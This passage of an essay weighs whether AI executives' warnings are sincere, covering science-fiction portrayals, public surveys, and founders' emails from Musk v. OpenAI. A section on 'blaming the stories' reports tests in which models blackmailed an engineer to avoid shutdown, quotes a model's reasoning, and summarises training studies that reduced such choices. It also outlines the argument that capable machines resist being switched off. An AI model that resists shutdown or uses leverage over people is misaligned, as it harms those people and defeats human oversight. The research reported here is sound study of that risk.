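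Whether a warning is cheap talk depends on how it affects the developer's business. Defenders say that warnings scare off customers and attract regulators. If so, they are costly signals, and the first row of the table is wrong. Critics say that warnings bring in money. The dispute over sincerity therefore depends partly on how audiences respond to warnings, so studying the executives alone cannot settle it.

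Each account of the warnings predicts different evidence, but some kinds of evidence distinguish the accounts better than others. Concern among people outside the companies is evidence against the view that talk of danger is only advertising. But capture predicts that concern as well as sincerity does, because companies seeking regulation for their own benefit need sincere allies. Lobbying is much better evidence for distinguishing capture from sincerity. The table below omits Chiang's argument because it is about what the imagined machine is like and doesn't predict when executives will mention it.

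| Account | Private papers | Product launches | Investor filings | Lobbying | Outsiders' views | Audiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger advertises power | Less fear than in public; talk of its publicity value | Warnings cluster around launches | Danger presented as proof of a powerful product | Against anything that slows sales | Calmer than the companies | Customers and investors value the company more after a warning |
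| Fear brings rules that shut out rivals | Plans to use rules against competitors | Little connection; warnings peak when lawmakers are drafting | New rules described as bearable | For licences and for rules that weigh most on newcomers and open models | Possibly just as worried | The public wants strict rules and lets large firms help write them |
| The future crowds out the present | Plans to change the subject | Warnings follow scandals | Present harms listed at length, though executives seldom mention them | For rules on future systems, against rules on current ones | More worried about present harms | Concern about present harms falls |
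| Status, staff and capital | Sincere fear mixed with ambition | Warnings rise with hiring and fundraising | Danger and promise told as one story | For public money and a seat at the table | Most alarmed where careers depend on AI's importance | Recruits and investors are drawn in |
| Companies understate the danger | More fear than in public | Reassurance | Franker than speeches, because the law demands it | Against binding rules | More worried than the companies, especially former employees | Customers and investors pull back after a warning |
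| Plain sincerity | The same fear as in public, and older than the company | Warnings follow test results, even when they delay a launch | The same risks as in speeches | For rules that bind the company itself | About as worried | No particular prediction |

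## What science fiction and Hollywood taught people to expect

When executives began warning about AI in 2023, their listeners already knew the story from a century of books and films. The fear is older than the computer, so AI companies didn't invent it, but they can still use it by repeating the story or laughing at it.

### Six machines and how they go wrong

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. His robots are artificial workers made of something like flesh, and a company sells them around the world as cheap labour and later as soldiers. They revolt after a scientist at the factory makes some of them more human, and they kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Čapek put much of the blame on the business. As the robots close in, one of the directors says that management never controlled the output because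 the firm was meeting the whole world's demand for robots. Altman and Amodei say something similar when they argue that AI will come whatever their companies do.

Isaac Asimov was tired of robot uprisings, and from 1940 he wrote stories about robots designed to be safe. "Runaround" (1942) set out his Three Laws: a robot may not harm a human, must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. In the story, a robot sent to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury runs in circles around it, because its drive to obey a casually worded order is exactly as strong as its drive to avoid the danger there. Asimov's robots go wrong by following their rules, yet some readers have taken the rules for a safety plan. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, points out that Asimov would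 have had no story if the Laws worked perfectly, and she finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to them.

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), speaks calmly as it murders most of the crew. Stanley Kubrick's film only partly explains why. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL's makers built it to report accurately, but officials then ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the astronauts. HAL starts to malfunction under the strain, and when the astronauts plan to disconnect it, it starts killing them so that it can carry on.

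James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) explains less about why its machine turns on people. Skynet, a military network, decides in an instant that all humans are a threat and builds metal skeletons to hunt them. The sequel adds that Skynet struck back when its operators tried to switch it off, which makes it more like HAL, but people remember the skeletons.

In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, the voice of his operating system. Samantha is kind and more capable than advertised. He later learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Eventually the operating systems outgrow humans and leave. In *Ex Machina* (2014), the head of a search-engine company builds a robot called Ava and brings in an employee to judge whether she is conscious. Ava tells the employee different things when the cameras fail. She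 charms him into helping her escape, then leaves him locked in the building.

Most of these machines do harm because their makers gave them conflicting orders or because people stood in the way of their goals, not because they hate anyone. They are very good at what they do. Only HAL makes the kind of plain mistake that chatbots make, when it wrongly predicts that part of an antenna will fail, and few people remember that scene. So audiences learned to associate danger in a machine with brilliance, and the advertising version of the self-interest charge depends on that association.

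### What the British public had heard

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction about AI and sorted their contents into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will free them from work, for example, and fear that it will make them redundant. The difference between each hope and its fear is whether people control the AI. A weapon fulfils the hope of dominance as long as it obeys its owner, and the matching fear is that it will stop obeying and rise up.

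In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then asked 1,078 people, chosen to represent the British population, to rate each of the eight ideas from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited. The survey measured likelihood in the same way.

| Idea | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
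| Ease (hope) | Take over more everyday tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance (hope) | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Immortality (hope) | Improve medicine so much that we live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
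| Inhumanity (fear) | Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Gratification (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | Make us prefer its company to other people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |

The survey came out in 2019, four years before the two open letters. Nearly half of the respondents already worried about computers becoming more powerful than people, and three in ten thought it likely. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the view that AI companies imposed the fear on the public. But the statement about an uprising was mild and did not mention anyone dying, and more people worried about obsolescence.

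It is less clear that people got their fears from films. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 156 mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. People may well forget where they picked up an idea. Cave and colleagues considered the number of mentions too small to support a conclusion and suggested interviewing people about their sources.

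The Royal Society's report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which grew out of workshops with researchers and writers, was more confident that stories distort the debate. It argued that popular portrayals give AI a body, usually a human one, and swing between extremes of hope and fear. Cave and colleagues write that people who picture AI as a robot may worry about machines with guns and overlook biased algorithms, which have no body. This concern is reasonable, but it rests on expert judgement rather than a measured effect.

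Films have also given people a picture of who builds AI. In *Who makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney examined 142 influential films from 1920 to 2020 and found 116 AI scientists, of whom 8% were women. Many of the men were portrayed as geniuses. Stories about a lone genius leave out investors, competitors and customers, who explain much of what AI companies do. Even so, the British respondents recognised the role of companies. Almost 62% said they could not influence how AI develops, and several blamed business, one of them writing that companies "will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks".

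### Do the stories change minds?

Only a handful of experiments have tested whether fiction changes what people believe about AI, and most of them exposed people to very little fiction. Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter described theirs on the politics site Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets by themselves. The survey called these weapons "killer robots" for some respondents and "autonomous weapons" for others. Before giving their views, half were also asked which science-fiction films and series they had seen, to remind them of the films. Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased their opposition.

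That could mean years of films had changed the fans' minds, but people who already distrust machines may also enjoy films about machines going wrong. The reminder was assigned at random, so its effect on the fans is better evidence, though only of what fans have in mind while filling in a questionnaire.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested whether pictures change people's support for AI. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI and randomly added a hopeful sentence, a frightening one that said AI "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. They also randomly showed people pictures of Siri and Alexa, pictures of friendly household robots, pictures of Skynet and another film villain, or no pictures. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves but had a small effect in combination with the text. Support for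 AI was lowest, at 2.22 on a scale from 0 to 4, among people who saw the film villains with the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful one. Because these two groups read different sentences as well as seeing different pictures, the gap between them overstates the effect of the pictures.

A whole film might have more effect than a picture. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot, and showed 27 others a film about a supposed time machine. Afterwards, the students who watched the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanlike robots are. Students with a clearer idea felt more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there two weeks later. Only the film's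 effect on how clear an idea students had comes directly from the experiment, and 56 students is a very small sample. The film is also affectionate, so the study suggests that fiction can make people want a robot, but it did not test whether *The Terminator* makes them afraid of one.

The causal evidence is thin, and research from 2025 and 2026 has not filled the gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts something to read, but used essays, a forecast and a news article rather than fiction. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) examines how exposure to news and entertainment correlates with people's views, as Brewer, Bingaman and Paintsil (2022) had done in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Surveys like these can't separate the effect of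 a film from the tastes of those who choose to watch it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which tracked American opinion from 2024 to 2025, left it to future studies to establish whether media exposure causes negative views.

Interviews give a better idea of what people do with the stories. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT's release and half after. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven mentioned it anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This also makes a clean experiment difficult, because researchers would struggle to find a control group with no exposure to these stories, even secondhand.

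Very few of the students took the films as forecasts. Most thought the films contained some truth, greatly exaggerated, and expected anything so dramatic to be 100 to 200 years away. But the films did influence what they could imagine. Students described wars and machine dictatorships in detail when asked for a terrible future, while many could describe little more than better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes when asked for a wonderful one. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of chatbots, and talked more about jobs and misinformation.

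### A president watches *WarGames*

A film can change policy if the president sees it. In the best-documented case, which the journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed in *Dark Territory* (2016), Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. In the film, a teenager looking for new video games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about missiles, Reagan put down his notes and told the plot to the officials and members of Congress there. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Officials spent the next fifteen months on reviews and drafts, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of government computers.

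The screenwriters had asked Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, whether an outsider could really dial into such a computer, and he told them it was possible. Ware had been writing about the weakness of networked computers since 1967, sixteen years before the film led a president to ask about it. The film's computer also acts on its own and can't tell a game from a war, but the directive dealt with hackers.

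The directive also benefited the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, by giving it a leading part in protecting computers across the government. Members of Congress objected to an intelligence agency having that power over civilian systems, and in 1987 they passed a law giving most of the civilian work to another body. No one, including the agency, had used Hollywood to bring about the agency's new role. The agency had expertise to offer when a frightened president wanted something done. AI companies are in roughly the same position when they advise lawmakers.

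Forty years later, also at Camp David, Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain before signing an executive order on AI in October 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. But Biden had been discussing AI with scientists for months by then, and nobody has traced any clause of the order to the film.

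### What the founders took from fiction

AI executives tend to cite the genre's friendlier works. Musk named SpaceX's landing ships after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, and his company xAI said it modelled its chatbot, Grok, on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Hassabis has also praised the *Culture* books. Amodei took the title of *Machines of Loving Grace* from a Richard Brautigan poem and discussed one of Banks's novels near the end of the essay. He opened *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film *Contact*.

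The Culture, the society in Banks's novels, is a curious favourite utopia for some of the founders who warn about losing control of AI. Its citizens live in peace and plenty, and vastly superior machines called Minds make nearly all the important decisions. The Minds are kind and few citizens seem to object, but this comes close to the permanent loss of human control that counts as an existential risk.

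OpenAI borrowed from a film to present a product. Altman had praised *Her* in 2023 for predicting how people would talk to AI. On 13 May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a new voice assistant for ChatGPT, he posted the word "her". Many listeners thought that one of the voices, called Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced the AI in the film. A week later, Johansson said that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice the system, telling her that her voice would comfort people, and that she had refused. She said he had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew Sky, but said that the voice belonged to another actress, whom it had cast before contacting Johansson. The Washington Post later reviewed documents that supported this.

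So the casting was probably not an imitation, but Altman's post invited the comparison. He wanted the warmth of the film's first half and didn't mention the second, in which the man discovers how many others Samantha is in love with. A year earlier, Altman had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. A person can consistently fear one AI system and sell another. But the post shows a company using fiction to make AI seem safe and familiar, while critics who call the warnings self-interested usually accuse companies of making AI seem dangerous.

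Recent films have turned to the companies themselves. In *Mountainhead* (2025), four technology moguls at a mountain lodge start to discuss which countries they might take over, while one man's AI video tools set off violence around the world. Luca Guadagnino has filmed *Artificial*, about the days in 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The documentary *The AI Doc* (2026) interviews Altman, Amodei and Hassabis alongside people who think these executives' work will kill everyone. Techdirt's review, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, complains that the documentary opens with the worst predictions and "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it".

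### Blaming the stories

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including a century of stories about machines that rebel. In 2025, Amodei's company, Anthropic, reported that its own models and those of other companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test, threatening to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. In January 2026, Amodei suggested that stories of rebellious machines might shape what a model expects of itself and so lead it to rebel. Four months later, according to Euronews (2026), Anthropic wrote on X that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

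The technical account in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reflects worse on Anthropic, because it mainly blames gaps in the company's safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model worked by itself and could use tools such as email. The researchers think that, with little training for that situation, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. It "most likely learned" those expectations from science fiction.

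Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had a different name, which suggests that Claude was partly playing a character. Researchers also found that models misbehaved less after training on new stories about AIs that behave well, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a large set of such stories and of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

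This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but weaker evidence that stories had made it behave badly, because Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model without science fiction and compare the two. They also found that a small set of conversations in which Claude gave people ethical advice worked very well, but this does not show that a lack of such conversations had caused the blackmail.

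Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to the missing experiment. They trained fairly small language models from scratch on different selections of text, then gave them thousands of scenarios with a choice between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The main set of questions gave these results:

| Training text | Misaligned choices |
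|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Web text with most material about AI removed | 31% |
| Web text plus invented documents about misbehaving AI | 51% |
| Web text plus invented documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

What people write about AI seems to affect how a model behaves, and adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. But the extra text about misbehaving AI made no difference on a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. And after the further training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe, the model trained on that text behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text.

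The study doesn't isolate the effect of fiction either. The filter removed news and research about AI along with novels, and the invented documents included research papers and lecture transcripts as well as film plots. Tice and colleagues point out that training text also contains technical papers on how AI might deceive its makers. If stories about dangerous AI make models worse, essays by AI executives about dangerous AI might too. Anthropic's post on X attributed the trouble to what other people had written, but Anthropic chooses the text it first trains its models on and how it trains them afterwards.

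### "That is only science fiction"

People often dismiss warnings about AI as coming from films. It makes sense to give little weight to a fear of AI based only on *The Terminator*. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI, argued in a 2007 essay that a discussion of AI should not start from *The Matrix* or *The Terminator*, because a vivid story feels like evidence without being evidence. But a claim can appear in a film and still be true. Jules Verne wrote about men flying around the Moon a century before NASA sent anyone there, though he wrongly imagined that a cannon would launch them.

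The technical argument for worrying about AI needs no hatred, consciousness or metal skeleton. In outline it goes like this:

1. A machine acts so as to reach some target, and its makers have got the target slightly wrong.
2. Whatever the target is, the machine is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, has plenty of resources and prevents people from changing its target.
3. So a machine capable enough to work this out will tend to resist being switched off, unless its makers have found a way to prevent that.

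The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the second step with a robot that has to fetch the coffee, which it can't do if it is dead. Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Seymour denies that language models have targets of their own. Others accept the first two steps but think ordinary training will produce machines that don't resist being switched off. Engineers and experiments can settle these disputes, and film plots have no bearing on them.

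The blackmail test shows how hard it can be to separate the argument from the stories. In one case, the model had the harmless-sounding goal of serving American interests. Its written reasoning was that being decommissioned "would permanently end that capability", so it decided to use the affair. This is almost exactly the reasoning of Russell's coffee robot. It is also what an AI in a thriller would say, and Kutasov and colleagues think the model was drawing on such characters. The harm to the blackmailed engineer would be the same under either explanation, but if they are right, the problem may be easier to fix than the argument implies, since developers can supply better characters.

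### Who gains from the robot

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call their coalition the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and their opponents accuse them of scaremongering. Carpenter thinks both sides overestimate the name's effect. It seems to influence media coverage of the campaign but not public opinion, and she concludes that campaigners are "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

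The attention that science fiction brings also causes problems for people who want to discuss extinction seriously. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, told Scientific American, in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, that in the early days every article about the institute's work "had a Terminator in it". The institute still uses fiction itself. In 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones murder students and politicians, and it has since run contests for stories about good futures with AI.

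Mocking the fear of killer robots helps people who want fewer rules on AI. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen placed the fear of AI in a line of myths from Prometheus to *Frankenstein*, and joked that no newspaper story about AI panic is complete without a red-eyed Terminator robot. Newspapers do use that image, but readers who laugh at it can skip the argument about targets. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots.

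Developers who warn about AI can also benefit from science fiction's robot, because it looks nothing like their products. Someone who expects the danger to be a metal skeleton in a hundred years sees no reason to worry about a helpful voice on the phone. Chiang's complaint that Silicon Valley imagined a devil in its own image applies here, since a monster on screen draws attention away from the company that built it, although *R.U.R.* and *Ex Machina* show the company too.

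Amodei has tried to distance himself from science fiction. In 2024 he complained that people often discuss radical AI futures in a "sci-fi" tone, which makes others take them less seriously. In January 2026 he criticised the more sensational warnings for using language that recalled religion or science fiction. Yet his fear of a swarm of agents taking over the internet resembles the plot of *Terminator 3*. He based that fear on real incidents, which people can examine separately from the film.

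## What founders wrote in private and before they had companies

A public warning is weak evidence of what an executive believes if it also helps the business. People have less reason to pretend in a letter to a colleague, and founders who wrote about the danger before they had companies had no product to advertise. If the warnings were only a sales pitch, founders would probably sound calmer in private than in public, and they would discuss the value of frightening people.

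In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accusing them of turning a charity he had funded into a business. The case made public years of emails between the founders, so it is now possible to check what they wrote in private. A reader collected the emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. More came out in 2026, at the trial and in a long New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

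Each side published what helped its case. OpenAI (2024) published its selection under the heading *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The selection starts in November 2015, so it omits Altman's first proposal to Musk six months earlier. OpenAI's copy of a 2018 email suggesting new board members shows only a black bar for each name. In the archive's copy, a comment beside one name says that she ran an industry partnership that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

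The archive contains no email in which Altman called the danger nonsense. Musk's lawyers, who selected emails for it, wanted to show that the founders had deceived him, so they had good reason to include such an email if they found one. Its absence would mean much less if OpenAI alone had chosen the emails.

Even private messages are written with a reader in mind. Altman was writing to Musk, a very rich man who feared AI and whose money Altman wanted. When Musk texted Altman in October 2022 to complain about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, Altman asked Shivon Zilis, an adviser close to both men, how to reply and showed her a draft before he sent it.

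### The sceptic in the room

The earliest document is an edited transcript of a conversation on 27 October 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded. Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford with nothing to sell, and two friends met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to question the institute's strategy. The conversation was not strictly private, since MIRI (2014) published the transcript with a summary that all the participants had approved.

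Alexander cites the meeting as evidence that company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. The full transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, supports a weaker claim. Amodei took the possibility of "world-ending AIs" seriously enough to discuss it for a day, but he spent much of that day arguing that Yudkowsky exaggerated the danger.

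Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile and then, once it is powerful enough, covers the world in smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because a machine that could make people smile would need a detailed understanding of what makes them happy. He also suggested that many dangerous AIs would misunderstand the world in some basic way and fail before they could threaten anyone. Yudkowsky replied that working is necessary but not sufficient for an AI to be safe.

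Amodei then proposed safeguards. The AI could print out its plans and predictions for people to read, and its makers could limit how much it stored between tasks, which would give it less room to manipulate them. Yudkowsky expected the printout to be too long and strange for anyone to follow. Amodei thought they mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to see what such a system was doing, and how hard developers would try. He was also more hopeful than Yudkowsky about politics. He thought it was fairly easy to rally people behind safety, and pointed out that NASA took the risk of asteroids seriously.

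Amodei was interested in the danger before he had a stake in AI, but he wasn't as alarmed then as he is now. Between 2013 and 2026, AI improved enormously and he came to own part of a company that builds it. We can't tell from the transcript which of these changed his mind.

One of his current worries does predate Anthropic. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He wondered how to get newcomers to cooperate once they saw how powerful AI was, adding, "My hope is that we can." He tries to solve the same problem in his 2026 essays on pacing.

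### Eleven weeks in 2015

Altman was initially more frightened than Amodei. In early 2015, while running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, he wrote two posts on his personal blog. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. He wrote that the machine could wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, even if it wasn't evil.

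In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Sam Altman called for governments to regulate AI, as Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported on 6 March. He wrote that superhuman AI was "probably still decades away" and admitted that the more one thinks about a remedy, "the less possible it seems".

On 25 May, about eleven weeks later, he emailed Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, the researchers would get start-up-like pay, and the project would "aggressively support all regulation".

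The email contains nearly all of the "better us than them" argument, before the laboratory existed. Together, the posts and the email support two conclusions that people often treat as incompatible: Altman feared AI before he had a laboratory to promote, and he then used that fear as a reason to found one and to ask a rich man for help. Someone can sincerely warn of a danger and also sell protection from it. The suspicious part of the email is the step from "nobody can stop this" to "so we should do it first", not the fear itself. Altman took that step only when he had a project to propose.

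Altman's joke about the end of the world and great companies dates from an interview at a conference that June. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, recorded that Altman also said in the interview that as president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research on AI safety, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. When he made the joke, he had therefore already begun to act on the worry and had some money invested in addressing it.

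On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. A board of five, including the two of them, would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when the answer wasn't obvious. They had also been discussing a public letter on regulation, which Altman wanted to hold until the lab was running. He would then release it with a message saying that, now they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

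This email comes closer than any other in the archive to showing a founder timing a warning to suit his organisation. Altman expected more people to support the letter after the launch, so he may have just wanted the letter to succeed. The capture theory predicts plans to use rules against competitors, and he mentioned none. Still, he had just called this technology probably the greatest threat to humanity, and he chose to start building it before asking for constraints.

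### What a good cause is worth in salaries

Just before OpenAI launched that December, its founders talked constantly about publicity but hardly at all about doom. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk wrote to Altman. In their draft announcement, the founders promised to benefit humanity without having to earn a profit and warned recruits that the pay was low, but did not mention extinction. On the day of the launch, Altman reported that the recruits were in high spirits because DeepMind, which was expected to make counteroffers, didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

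By a rough estimate from the emails, a reputation for virtue was apparently saving OpenAI hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on some of its researchers. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus a small share in Y Combinator. One of them had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, and Google was paying $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock to a researcher OpenAI hoped to hire. Reputation alone was not enough, though, since OpenAI had raised the whole founding team's pay by $100,000 the day after the launch.

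Recruitment also influenced OpenAI's promise to share its research. In January 2016 someone sent Musk *Should AI Be Open*, an essay by Alexander that the Future of Life Institute reposted. It compared giving everyone powerful AI to sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to his co-founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". In a draft reply to a Wired fact-checker two months later, Brockman wrote that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology, but he didn't mention recruitment.

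When Brockman emailed Musk about salaries, Musk told him to offer more and wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was paying the bills and writing after midnight to a man who depended on his money, so he had little reason to pretend, and his fear looks real. But he mainly feared Hassabis, and he responded by spending more on the race.

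### Who would be the dictator

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised how much computing power they needed. Sutskever thought they could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, but $10 billion was far more than a charity could easily raise. In July Musk forwarded a news article about China's plans for AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed "100%" and set out a path from non-profit to for-profit company to government project.

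They then fell out over who would run the company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with more than half of the shares and "initial control", which he said would soon fade as the board grew. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, so it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had been driving their decisions. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

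Their letter is close to a costly signal, since it put their biggest source of money at risk. It doesn't prove their motives were pure, because refusing Musk also let them keep control. Everyone in the exchange feared that one person would control AGI, and thought the remedy was to give more control to himself or his friends. The fear helped each of them in the negotiation, and it may have been sincere in every case.

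The same year, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In an early presentation to executives, Hedley explained how OpenAI might avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker that Brockman couldn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Amodei's plan of September 2026 closely resembles Hedley's proposal.

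If Hedley remembers correctly, OpenAI considered something like pacing nine years before its rivals endorsed it, but its president, Greg Brockman, thought about winning instead. This evidence is weaker than an email because, although the presentation existed at the time, Brockman's words come from Hedley's memory. Hedley has also since campaigned against OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

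Brockman wrote his diary only for himself, though Musk's lawyers later obtained it for the lawsuit. In 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That September he and Sutskever had told Zilis that they wanted to keep the non-profit, and knew they would have to guarantee it to Musk. In November Brockman wrote in the diary that he didn't want to say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI says that Musk's side quoted the diary out of context. Even so, the entries are good evidence that Brockman was ambitious and uncomfortable about it. They don't show whether he feared AI, because he could have wanted a billion dollars and still worried that AI would kill everyone.

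### "Our biggest tool"

Brockman expressed both the fear and the ambition in another email. On 31 January 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that evening with a plan to expand from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. In the same email, he wrote, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground."

He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed elsewhere. He said "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and that OpenAI should make clear it was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. It should also offer governments unbiased advice, because officials mistrusted what companies told them. Researchers should see OpenAI as a source of public good.

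Brockman apparently saw no conflict between "tool" and "everyone dies", and there need not be one, though a critic could quote only the first and a defender only the second. He thought that taking the danger seriously was right and that it would bring OpenAI staff, money and influence. This fits the account in which sincere fear mixes with ambition better than it fits a pure sales pitch or plain sincerity. He was also writing to a donor who was about to leave and who cared about safety and about beating Google, and Brockman promised him both.

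Such a tool works only while others believe in it, and they can keep believing after the behaviour behind it has stopped. Brockman sent the email less than three months after the diary entry about the non-profit. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

### What came out in 2026

The New Yorker investigation that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16* (2026) reports that Altman warned American intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI could match it only with billions of dollars from the government. When they asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He promised one official that he would follow up, but never did. Altman says he doesn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way.

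The other story is about what staff called the "countries plan". According to Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, Brockman wanted to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund OpenAI, because not funding it would be "kind of dangerous". Executives discussed the approach with at least one possible donor, then dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he wasn't serious, but Farrow and Marantz also had documents from the time.

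These two episodes are the best evidence in the record that people at OpenAI exaggerated or manufactured a danger for money. In both cases the danger was a rival country getting ahead, which governments pay to prevent. Neither involved exaggerating the risk of extinction. The staff who threatened to leave also matter, because OpenAI had hired people who took its mission seriously and could hold it to that mission.

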